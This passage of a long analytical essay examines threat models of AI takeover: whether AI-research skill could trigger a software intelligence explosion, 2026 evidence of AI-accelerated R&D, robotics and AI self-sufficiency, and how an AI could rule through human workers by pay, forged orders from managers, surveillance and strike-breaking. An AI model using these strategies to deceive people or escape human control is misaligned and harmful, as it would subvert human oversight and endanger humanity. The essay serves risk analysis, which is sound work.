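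AI's progress over the past five years is also weaker evidence for self-teaching than it looks, because people chose the skills, collected the data, built the practice environments and paid for the computing. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies that create environments to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. This progress shows that a rich industry can teach AI new skills. An AI working in secret would have to do the same with stolen hardware, no staff and no way to ask whether it was practising the right thing.

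The AI could instead wait for the industry to teach it the skills it lacks. That is easier and much safer, but companies mostly teach what customers will pay for, and their rivals soon teach their own AIs the same skills. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* raises a related doubt about AI that improves itself very quickly. Such an AI would have to learn about people almost entirely from records, without dealing with them as it trained. The author thinks it possible, though not plausible, that this would keep the AI from becoming a superhuman strategist.

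Ordinary jobs are also easier to learn than a takeover, because thousands of copies of an AI can practise them openly. A method that let an AI learn to manage conspirators from 100 attempts would probably let it learn bookkeeping, sales and hospital administration sooner. The breakthrough that would best help a narrow AI learn the skills it lacks would therefore also bring broad labour replacement much closer.

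An AI learning in secret could still become able to defeat humanity before AI can cheaply replace human labour, if it needed only two or three more skills while replacing workers required hundreds, as well as cheap robots. This is most likely if the AI can practise the missing skills in private and get quick feedback, as it often can with technical skills. If it has to learn how particular people behave over months or years, it will probably learn at the same pace as the AI systems that are taking over office work.

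## AI research as a source of other skills

Skill at AI research could speed up that learning, because a better training method can improve many abilities at once. For example, an AI that found a way to train models on a tenth of the usual experience would make persuasion, biology and planning easier to learn, even if it had never tried any of them. Breaking into another server, by comparison, gives an AI only that server. Many writers therefore treat AI research as the exception among narrow skills, since an AI with no other skill might use it to build a system that has the others.

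### Karnofsky's two arguments

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that people overrated the danger of cyberattacks and of AI persuading strangers, and that they should focus most of their concern on research.

About half of his reasoning is about research in general. He argued that humans, who are neither very strong nor very fast, rule over other animals because they invent things. He thinks the outcome of a long conflict between nations depends largely on who starts with more resources, who is defending and who has better technology. In a conflict with AI, humans would start with nearly all the resources and be defending, but better technology can overcome both advantages, as when a few attackers have guns and the defenders have none.

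This history is evidence for only part of what an early takeover requires. An invention brings power only after someone has built and used it, as with Fearon's imagined drone swarm.

Karnofsky also argued that even if AI were good at nothing but AI research, there would be a significant chance of a "capabilities explosion", in which AI improved far faster than it ever had. Every other danger, including the kinds of persuasion he otherwise dismisses, would then arrive before people had time to react.

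He gave even odds that, once AI can match human researchers one for one across all of AI research, several years' worth of progress would follow within six to twelve months. If there were a 60 per cent chance of reaching that point by some date, the chance of reaching it and then seeing such rapid progress would be about 30 per cent. Later in the interview he also gave even odds to a "godlike" intelligence within a year, which is a much more extreme outcome. His figure is best read as meaning that he finds both sides persuasive.

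He also had a practical reason for watching AI research. To learn whether AI could do robotics research, someone would have to spend months organising AI systems into teams and giving them all possible help, and he knew of nobody doing this. AI companies make that effort every day with their own research. A danger that began in AI research could therefore appear in company records well before it appeared in growth or unemployment figures, though the public would benefit only if companies released those records.

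### How the feedback loop works

Software efficiency is how much an AI system achieves with a given amount of computing power. If it doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of the same AI on the same chips. Those copies can do AI research and raise software efficiency again. This software feedback loop could continue for some time without new chips.

Diminishing returns work against the loop, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, ask whether the loop or diminishing returns has the stronger effect. The answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work anyone has put into AI software so far, doubles.

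If r is 2, doubling the cumulative effort makes software four times as efficient, so four times as many AI researchers can run on the same chips. The next doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work, but four times as many researchers finish it in half the time. If r is 0.5, the number of researchers grows by only about 41 per cent while the work still doubles, so the next doubling takes about 41 per cent longer.

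A similar calculation gives the time between doublings of software efficiency itself. For each one, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and twice as many researchers share it:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

The table applies this formula to an imaginary company whose first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings make its software about a thousand times as efficient.

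| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 171 years | 341 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 19 months | 8 years |
| 1 | The same | 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 weeks | 2 years 1 month |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 5 days | 13 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, but the outcome doesn't change abruptly at 1. A company with an r of 0.8 still gets its thousandfold improvement in eight years. With an r of 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 14 months, which is impossible, so r would have to fall as software approached whatever limit there is to its efficiency.

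Eth and Davidson examined how much past research effort had improved AI algorithms, and concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. But r is very uncertain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden use values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and if it is 3.6, each takes about 40 per cent less time. Their model, which also accounts for AI copies duplicating one another's work and for limits to efficiency, gives about a 60 per cent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

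Past science gives some reason to expect a low r. Karnofsky noted that Galileo could discover new physics by rolling balls down slopes, whereas physicists now need giant colliders. He expects AI to add so many researchers that progress will speed up anyway. That is a good reason to expect a burst of progress when AI first takes over the research. Whether that burst sustains itself depends on r, since progress will slow even with an enormous workforce if problems get harder faster than the workforce grows.

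### The shortage of computing power

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. Karnofsky imagines a company that hires a million copies of its best few dozen researchers but gets no more chips. Sceptics say very little would change, because the newcomers would be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

Karnofsky replies to the sceptics that AI companies pay enormous sums for a single outstanding researcher, which would make no sense if only chips mattered. A company with too much talent and too few chips would also look for improvements that needed less computing, or for ways to learn more from each experiment. The pay shows that one more excellent researcher is valuable, but not that the millionth would be. He accepts that the sceptics could be right after some amount of improvement.

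How much the shortage matters depends on how well thought can substitute for experiments. One common type of economic formula might set research effort equal to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. With a fixed number of chips, four times the labour would only double the effort, so r would have to exceed 2, rather than 1, for progress to keep accelerating. Past data are a poor guide to this substitution because AI companies were adding chips and researchers at the same time.

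However, better software also reduces the number of chips each experiment needs. If a test that needed 1,000 chips last year needs 500 now, the company can run two on the same hardware. This helps if results from small experiments carry over to large models. It helps much less if the benefits of the best new methods appear only at a scale nobody has reached. Davidson (2026) takes this possibility seriously in *Updates from METR report*.

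Eth and Davidson point out that training an AI system from scratch also takes months. If each generation took three months, there could be only four in a year, however good the researchers were. They think companies might find ways round both this delay and the cost of experiments. For example, a company could keep improving an existing model, or accept a smaller gain in exchange for a shorter training run.

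The loop could be dangerous even if progress did not keep accelerating. Davidson expects that automating AI research would still make progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that people could cope with that. Three years to prepare defences would shrink to between 12 and 18 months.

### What the companies' own research shows

Some direct evidence about the loop was available by late 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

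The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the growth rate at 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowers the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

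*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that Anthropic's use of computing power had not grown fast enough to explain the estimated doubling of its pace of progress. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If both estimates are right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

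Outsiders can't check the strongest part of this case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. That is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. The result surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

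Davidson concluded that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought, but he became only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. He divides the loop into three stages, in which more capable models provide more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. The evidence that better models provide more labour was much stronger than he had expected.

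Davidson's view of the second stage changed less. Anthropic's pace of progress doubled without its computing power growing correspondingly faster, which is evidence against the view of some economists that a shortage of chips would make extra labour almost useless. The shortage could still begin to matter at three or ten times the old pace. On the last stage, Davidson thinks some recent progress came from improvements that were unusually easy to find, especially through reinforcement learning, and that such a period can end.

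OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching over a training run, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

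In September, OpenAI had announced in an earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A success rate below one half on tasks of a few hours suggests that such an intern is useful but needs a lot of supervision. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

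More research activity also doesn't necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to speed up by less. A discussion of Thomas Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's coding figures explains why. If half of a project's time goes on coding and the other half on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding can only double the pace. Researchers might also use the saved time to test many more ideas, yet find good ones about as often as before.

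Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google's internal index of AI ability had risen steadily, and the company credited its new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

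These statements may be compatible. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. That help could be very useful without making progress faster than before, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company might need AI just to keep a steady pace. Kavukcuoglu also had a commercial reason to sound impressive. The safest conclusion is that AI has sped up research considerably at one leading company, but that nobody has yet shown the repeated acceleration that a runaway loop would produce.

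### The case that ordinary automation comes first

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy rather than from automating research. They soon left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary jobs, which gave them a financial interest in this forecast.

Part of their case is that economies grow when firms buy more machines, build more factories and employ more people, as well as through research, which people tend to credit with most of the rise in living standards. AI that could do ordinary jobs would expand machinery, factories and the workforce at once. Research is a small part of the economy, so automating it alone would leave most production as it was.

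That argument is about money more than power. Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about where the economic value lies, research might still be the faster way for an AI to gain control.

Erdil and Barnett's more relevant argument is that AI would spread widely through the economy before it fully automated research. Besides solving abstract problems, researchers plan projects that last for months, operate equipment, notice when a result looks wrong, and coordinate with colleagues and suppliers. An AI that could do all of this could also do a large share of other jobs. Erdil and Barnett add that AI research in particular depends on experiments, and therefore on chips, which limits what extra researchers can achieve.

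They have a strong case for chemistry or medicine, where research requires laboratories and physical work. AI research is unusual because nearly all of it is done on computers. By November 2026, AI had apparently doubled or nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, while American payrolls still showed no widespread displacement. AI seems to have had a large effect on research in this field before it had a large effect on employment.

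AI could take over AI research while it is still far too expensive for most jobs. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, and a few used almost ten times as much. Hardly any employer would pay that to help an accountant, but an AI company will pay it for research because its best researchers are extremely expensive and faster discoveries are worth a great deal to it. These companies employ so few researchers that replacing all of them would barely change national employment figures.

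None of this refutes Erdil and Barnett's claim, which is about full automation. AI had sped up AI research without automating it, and the tasks that AI still does badly may be the ones that require the broadest abilities.

### How narrow a skill AI research is

METR's measurements suggest that AI is strongest at the parts of research with clear answers. METR estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each of a large set of tasks, then fits a curve to predict how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 per cent (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours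 on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. If the trend continued, models would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in nine or ten months.

Those are mostly software tasks whose results a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which is part of its researchers' job. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar weakness in judgement when it tested models on its own everyday work.

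At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. An AI that could do these things well would have something close to an executive's judgement, which is hard to call a narrow skill. It could probably run projects in many other businesses too. The evidence from 2026 supports this part of Erdil and Barnett's argument better than the rest.

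An AI may still learn good judgement about AI research more easily than good judgement about people. A small experiment can show within hours or days whether an idea was good, and an AI company has records of thousands of such experiments to train on. But it is harder to use reinforcement learning to teach an AI to choose a new research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right. So AI might become very good at picking the next experiment while remaining poor at deciding what the field should attempt.

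AI might not need to acquire that judgement itself, since human researchers could supply it. A company could let AI write the code, run the experiments and search for improvements, while a few hundred people chose the direction. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which the results on judgement give some reason to doubt. But researchers working with a narrow AI could build a broad successor long before the narrow AI could do so alone.

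In that case the danger comes from the successor, which people will have built on purpose. The narrow AI would gain power only if the successor served its aims, so it would have to influence the training without the developers noticing. It would also face the same problem as they do, because nobody yet has a reliable way to choose a more capable AI's goals. An AI that was superb at making models more capable might create a successor that was no more loyal to it than to people, and humanity could then lose control to the successor rather than to the narrow AI.

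The successor would still be slow to learn skills that take months of practice with real people. A fast loop should first produce better programmers, hackers and mathematicians, so for a while it might make AI's skills more uneven.

If it continued past that stage, the result would probably be an AI that could do almost any desk job. That AI would become able to take power and to replace office workers at about the same time, but replacing physical workers would have to wait until there were enough robots. A takeover that began with AI research could well happen during that wait, but the AI that carried it out would by then have more than one outstanding skill.

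## Dependence on human workers before and after a takeover

An AI that took power before there were enough capable robots would still need people to keep it running. Its copies would run on chips in buildings that need electricity and cooling. People run the power stations, replace failed parts, mine the raw materials, make the chips and transport everything. The table gives a rough idea of how soon an AI's operation would suffer if people stopped doing this work.

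| Human work | What would happen to the AI without it |
|---|---|
| Running power stations and grids | It would shut down within hours or days, once backup generators ran out of fuel |
| Maintaining cooling systems | Its chips could overheat within minutes of a serious fault |
| Repairing servers and networks | It would lose computing power over months |
| Making new chips | It would stop growing, then shrink over several years as old chips failed |
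| Mining and transport | It would last as long as its stocks of fuel and parts |

An AI that killed everyone before it could do all the work it depends on would destroy itself too, but one that ruled over people would still have workers. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI systems might plausibly keep firm control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks. An AI that aims to survive would therefore need to be able to do much more before killing everyone than before taking control.

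### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. To avoid shutting down, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace the machinery they depend on. They could at first grow by improving their software to fit more copies onto existing chips, but Cotra expects those improvements to run out. To keep growing, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power stations.

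Under this definition, AI that could run power stations through robots would not be self-sufficient if people still ran all of them. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready.

In another post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains that an industry can be highly automated and still depend completely on people. Farms would probably lose well over 90 per cent of their output without machines, but they would lose all of it without people, because no tractor or harvester can run a farm. She says that machines reach "adequacy" in an industry when it could keep running, if poorly, without people. They reach "parity" when removing the machines would do more harm than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output, as in chess. An AI that had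 reached adequacy in making chips, electricity and everything else it runs on would be roughly self-sufficient.

Self-sufficient AI could come before or after broad labour replacement. It might come first because the AIs would not need nurses or teachers and could use robots that were too expensive for most employers. It might come later because the AIs would have to do every essential task in their own supply chain, whereas broad labour replacement could leave the most awkward jobs to people.

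Forecasts of self-sufficient AI differ widely. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an exchange in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, puts the chance of it arriving within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

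Lee's caution comes from reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years earlier, he had written that Starship's wheeled food-delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits held them back, rather than the lack of any major technology.

### Whether robots lack brains or bodies

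Cotra points out that factories already make thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of humanoid robots a year. She thinks poor software is the main reason they are not yet useful. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors, and picking up something fragile without crushing it takes exactly the right force.

Robots may need touch less than it seems. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer recalls expecting that robots would need to sense force to put a key in a lock or spread peanut butter. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence learned both tasks by sight alone, after people had guided them through the motions many times. But Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, report that the robot was about five times slower than a person at using a key and had probably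 trained on the same locks. The company's robots succeeded about 52 per cent of the time across the test's tasks.

Repair work may be particularly hard for robot hands, because a robot that can take a machine apart can't necessarily put it back together. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects Google DeepMind's own figures for an earlier model, which show a robot succeeding in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in.

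Results from autumn 2026 nevertheless support Cotra's view that poor software was holding robots back. The robotics company XDOF tests AI models on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. According to the Chinese news report *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 per cent of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

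Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes the same trend across five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. General language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system designed for robots. But most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are still slow.

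Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows how uneven these skills are. The firm had language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 61 successes in 100 episodes across ten tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry in the washing machine.

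Because the robot was simulated, the test can't show how long real motors would last or how well real fingers would grip. None of the ten tasks involved repairs, which are much of what an AI would need robots for.

Google DeepMind's best-known result comes from real factories. Humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers with a 96 per cent success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The head of Apptronik, which makes the robots, said that a few weeks of extra training had been enough and that performance fell only slightly on the real line (宋, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026).

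That was a proof of concept with one kind of task. Google did not disclose how long the robots worked, how many attempts they made or how fast the line ran, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. It is also unclear what counts as one success. If a success is a single bracket and a container needs ten, the robot would fill about two in three containers without a mistake (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66).

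Playground calculates that, if robots kept improving as fast as they have since September, the best system would by late 2027 succeed at about 90 per cent of the most difficult tasks in one major test on real robots. Each task would take it minutes and cost roughly $12. Playground's business is evaluating robots, and three months is a short period to extrapolate from. A person paid $20 an hour who did such a task in three minutes would cost $1. Employers would therefore keep the person, but an AI that needed a power station repaired would pay the $12. For a while, robots might be good enough for an AI's own needs but too expensive to replace most workers.

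Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, notes that GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds between movements and is far too large to run on board a robot. An AI's robots would therefore depend on a connection to a data centre if it used such a model to run them. If the power or network failed, the robots sent to repair it might stop too.

### Repairs, numbers and unwritten knowledge

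Lee worries at least as much about robots' durability as about their skill. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If an AI needed ten million robots and each broke down once a week, it would need 520 million repairs a year, many of them done by robots that broke down just as often. With only 1,000 robots, it would need 52,000 repairs a year, which Lee thinks an AI could manage.

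How long it would take to build enough robots depends on when the count starts. If factories make 10,000 this year and double production every year, they will have made ten million after ten years and 100 million after a little more than thirteen. If production triples each year, they will reach 100 million in about nine. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, so he and Cotra largely agree about the speed of growth. But Cotra thinks today's robots may already be good enough to count as that prototype, while Lee thinks it does not exist yet.

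He also expects most automation to take a different form, with firms buying cheap, specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and paying someone to do the rest. This already happens in warehouses. Rivière and Denain describe Stretch, a robot that unloads heavy boxes, apparently faster than people do, but needs an employee to bring it to the right place. In such an economy, machines might do most of the world's work and still stop if people left. Broad labour replacement could then come decades before self-sufficient AI.

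The autumn results measure success at short tasks, so they don't settle this part of the argument. Lee said he would watch the number of humanoid robots, their cost and how easily they could be repaired. He added that good hands might not be essential, because people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs if robots were cheap and reliable enough.

An AI with enough robots might still not know how to run a chip factory. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

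Cotra argues that companies would probably have trained AI on that work already, because automating it would be profitable. She also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that the profits would be so large, because he thinks factories have already automated most of the routine work. The remaining workers fix unusual faults, and an AI has few examples of those to learn from.

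Trial and error would also be slow. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, and some mistakes show up only at the end, so an AI that needed twenty rounds of correction could spend five years on them. It might manage with older, simpler chips in the meantime. Cotra's answers are strongest for an AI that takes over gradually, while experts are still working and their employers are recording everything they do, and weakest for one that seizes power suddenly with a single skill.

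### Machines that grow

An AI might avoid relying on human factory workers by replacing factories altogether. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research until it produced tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves. In her January post, she imagines AI eventually running inside machines like bacteria, which reproduce within hours and consist of common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

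The attraction of such machines is how fast they could multiply. A gram of them that doubled every two hours would become a tonne in 40 hours, if it had enough food and energy. Real bacteria soon run out of both. The machines would also have to do useful computing or build things that did, which is much harder than reproducing.

Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find some way to do without people, but he thinks it might take decades. He compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Similarly, no factory can make a robot hand that heals the way a cut finger does.

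This is the only route to self-sufficiency that might depend mainly on one skill, technology research. It is also the most speculative, because nobody has made anything close to such a machine. Cotra argues only that it is hard to be confident the probability is very low. Until the machines existed, the AI would still need laboratory workers, electricity and chips.

### People with cameras and earpieces

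An AI might be able to do all the thinking and direct people to do the physical work well before robots can do everything. Cotra asked Lee about a world in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do all human work cost-effectively. He hoped people would not put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many human workers the AI would need. Cotra suggested that a thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, though he was not sure of the number. The work is spread across the world, so if the AI needs metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Other people have to climb telephone poles and pull cables through crawl spaces. Cotra guessed that today's AI also depends on tens of millions of people.

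An AI's dependence on labour protects humanity as a whole better than it protects any particular person. Even fifty million workers would be about 0.6 per cent of humanity. An AI that needed no one else could in principle keep running after letting more than 99 per cent of people die, although the workers would also need farmers, doctors and builders.

Instructions through an earpiece are also a poor substitute for training. In the 2025 laboratory trial, advice from AI did not clearly help novices, who may not have noticed when it was wrong. An AI that could watch through a camera would catch more mistakes, but it could not feel whether a bolt was about to shear. It would probably prefer to keep experienced workers in their jobs, although they would also be the most able to do hidden damage.

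### Pay, deception and force

The simplest way for an AI to get people to obey would be to pay them. People already run power stations and chip factories for wages, even if they don't approve of every customer. If a takeover left jobs, shops and wages much as they were, many would probably keep working. But wages are useful only if there is something to buy, so the AI would also have to keep farms, hospitals and courts working, or leave in place the people who run them.

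An AI could use deception to keep people working who would refuse if they knew the truth. It could send orders under the names of real managers and ministers, so that most workers noticed no change. This does not require changing anyone's political opinions, which proved hard to do for long in the persuasion experiments. However, managers meet in person and could discuss the orders they receive, and the AI would have to keep the secret for years. Its control would remain reversible until it could survive exposure.

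An AI without armed robots would need human guards to use force. AI could greatly reduce the number of people needed for surveillance. In the 1980s, East Germany's secret police used about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers to watch 16 million people. An AI that could see through phones and workplace cameras would need hardly any informers, but it would still need people to make arrests. In October 1989, the East German security forces did not act against a crowd of some 70,000 in Leipzig, and the government lost control of the country within weeks.

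A ruler can govern with very few administrators of its own. Around 1900, about a thousand senior officials, nearly all British, ran the administration of British India, which had more than 200 million people. An AI could assign a copy of itself to every district and never run short of officials.

But the British officials relied on hundreds of thousands of Indian clerks, policemen and soldiers, whose pay and position depended on British rule. When much of the Bengal Army rebelled in 1857, Britain sent troops from overseas and still needed more than a year to restore control. An AI without robots would have no troops of its own, so it would have to keep some people loyal enough to fight the others, perhaps by giving them privileges they would lose if it fell.

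### Strikes and sabotage

Strikes work best against a ruler who is not yet established. In March 1920, rebel troops led by Wolfgang Kapp and Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin and proclaimed a new German government. Workers called a general strike that cut off transport, power and water, while many civil servants refused to carry out orders. The coup collapsed within five days, although the rebels had met almost no armed resistance in the capital.

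An AI would be even more vulnerable to a strike than Kapp was, because it could not run without electricity. Power workers would have the most leverage, since they could shut the AI down in days, while chip makers might have to strike for years. But a general power cut would also stop hospitals and water pumps. An AI that had secured a few power stations for its own data centres could wait for hungry strikers to return to work, and it could try to break up a strike beforehand by reading the organisers' messages.

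An occupier can also outlast a strike if it has other workers. French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, in January 1923, and miners and railwaymen refused to cooperate. The French brought in their own railway staff. The German government printed money to support the strikers, which helped destroy its currency, and it called off the resistance in September. An AI could similarly replace strikers with robots. Even a modest number might be enough if they could keep the power stations it depended on running while people refused to work.

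Workers could sabotage an AI without organising. Suppose ten million people do essential work for an AI, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of attempting serious sabotage in a given year. The AI would face 1,000 attempts a year, and if it stopped 99 per cent of them, ten would still succeed. If it needed only 10,000 workers and stopped the same share of attempts, it would face about one attempt a year, and one would succeed about once a century. This is one reason to measure how many people AI depends on. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track this number, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough for a takeover.

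Workers' unwritten knowledge would make sabotage hard to detect. If only one engineer knows why a machine keeps failing, the AI can't easily tell a deliberate mistake from an honest one. It could punish every failure, but that would give engineers a reason to hide faults, and its factories would probably run worse.

An AI that ruled through human workers would therefore have to stay in power until robots could replace them, or find a way to make their obedience permanent. If people had a 10 per cent chance each year of overthrowing it, it would have a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting fifty. If their chance were 1 per cent a year, those figures would be 90 and 61 per cent. Cotra's and Lee's forecasts thus matter whether the AI means to rule humanity or to drive it extinct. An AI in power could shorten the wait by making the world's factories produce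 robots, though the workers would have good reason to build them badly.

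## How long a lead in one skill would last

An AI that had to rule through human workers for ten years would also have to stay ahead, for all ten, of everyone who might stop it. A narrow advantage is therefore decisive only if the AI can turn it into lasting power before rivals match it or defenders adapt to it:

conversion time < the shorter of imitation time and defence time.

Conversion time runs from when the AI gains the skill until people can no longer reverse its control. Imitation time runs until a rival that would oppose the AI is as good at the skill. Defence time runs until people have made the skill much less useful, even if nobody can match it. Rivals are often working on the same skill already, so imitation may be nearly complete when the lead begins. Defenders usually start only when they notice a threat, so secrecy delays defence more than imitation.

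Suppose, for illustration, that conversion would take 24 months on average, imitation 6 and defence 12, and that the chance of each finishing, if it hasn't already, is the same every month. The AI then has a one in seven chance of completing conversion before either imitation or defence is finished. That chance falls below 3 per cent if conversion consists of four successive stages averaging six months each, and rises to 57 per cent if it takes a single stage averaging three months.

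Governments have been slow to turn a technical lead into practical advantage. In interviews for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), senior national security figures often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. An AI that attacks through software can avoid some of this delay, but not if it needs soldiers, factories or ministries to act for it.

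### Two years in Mexico

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues that a small force can convert a modest advantage into power very quickly by defeating one rival, recruiting the losers and using them against the next. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. Kokotajlo was answering people who thought an AI that started in a laboratory would need godlike technology, because it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

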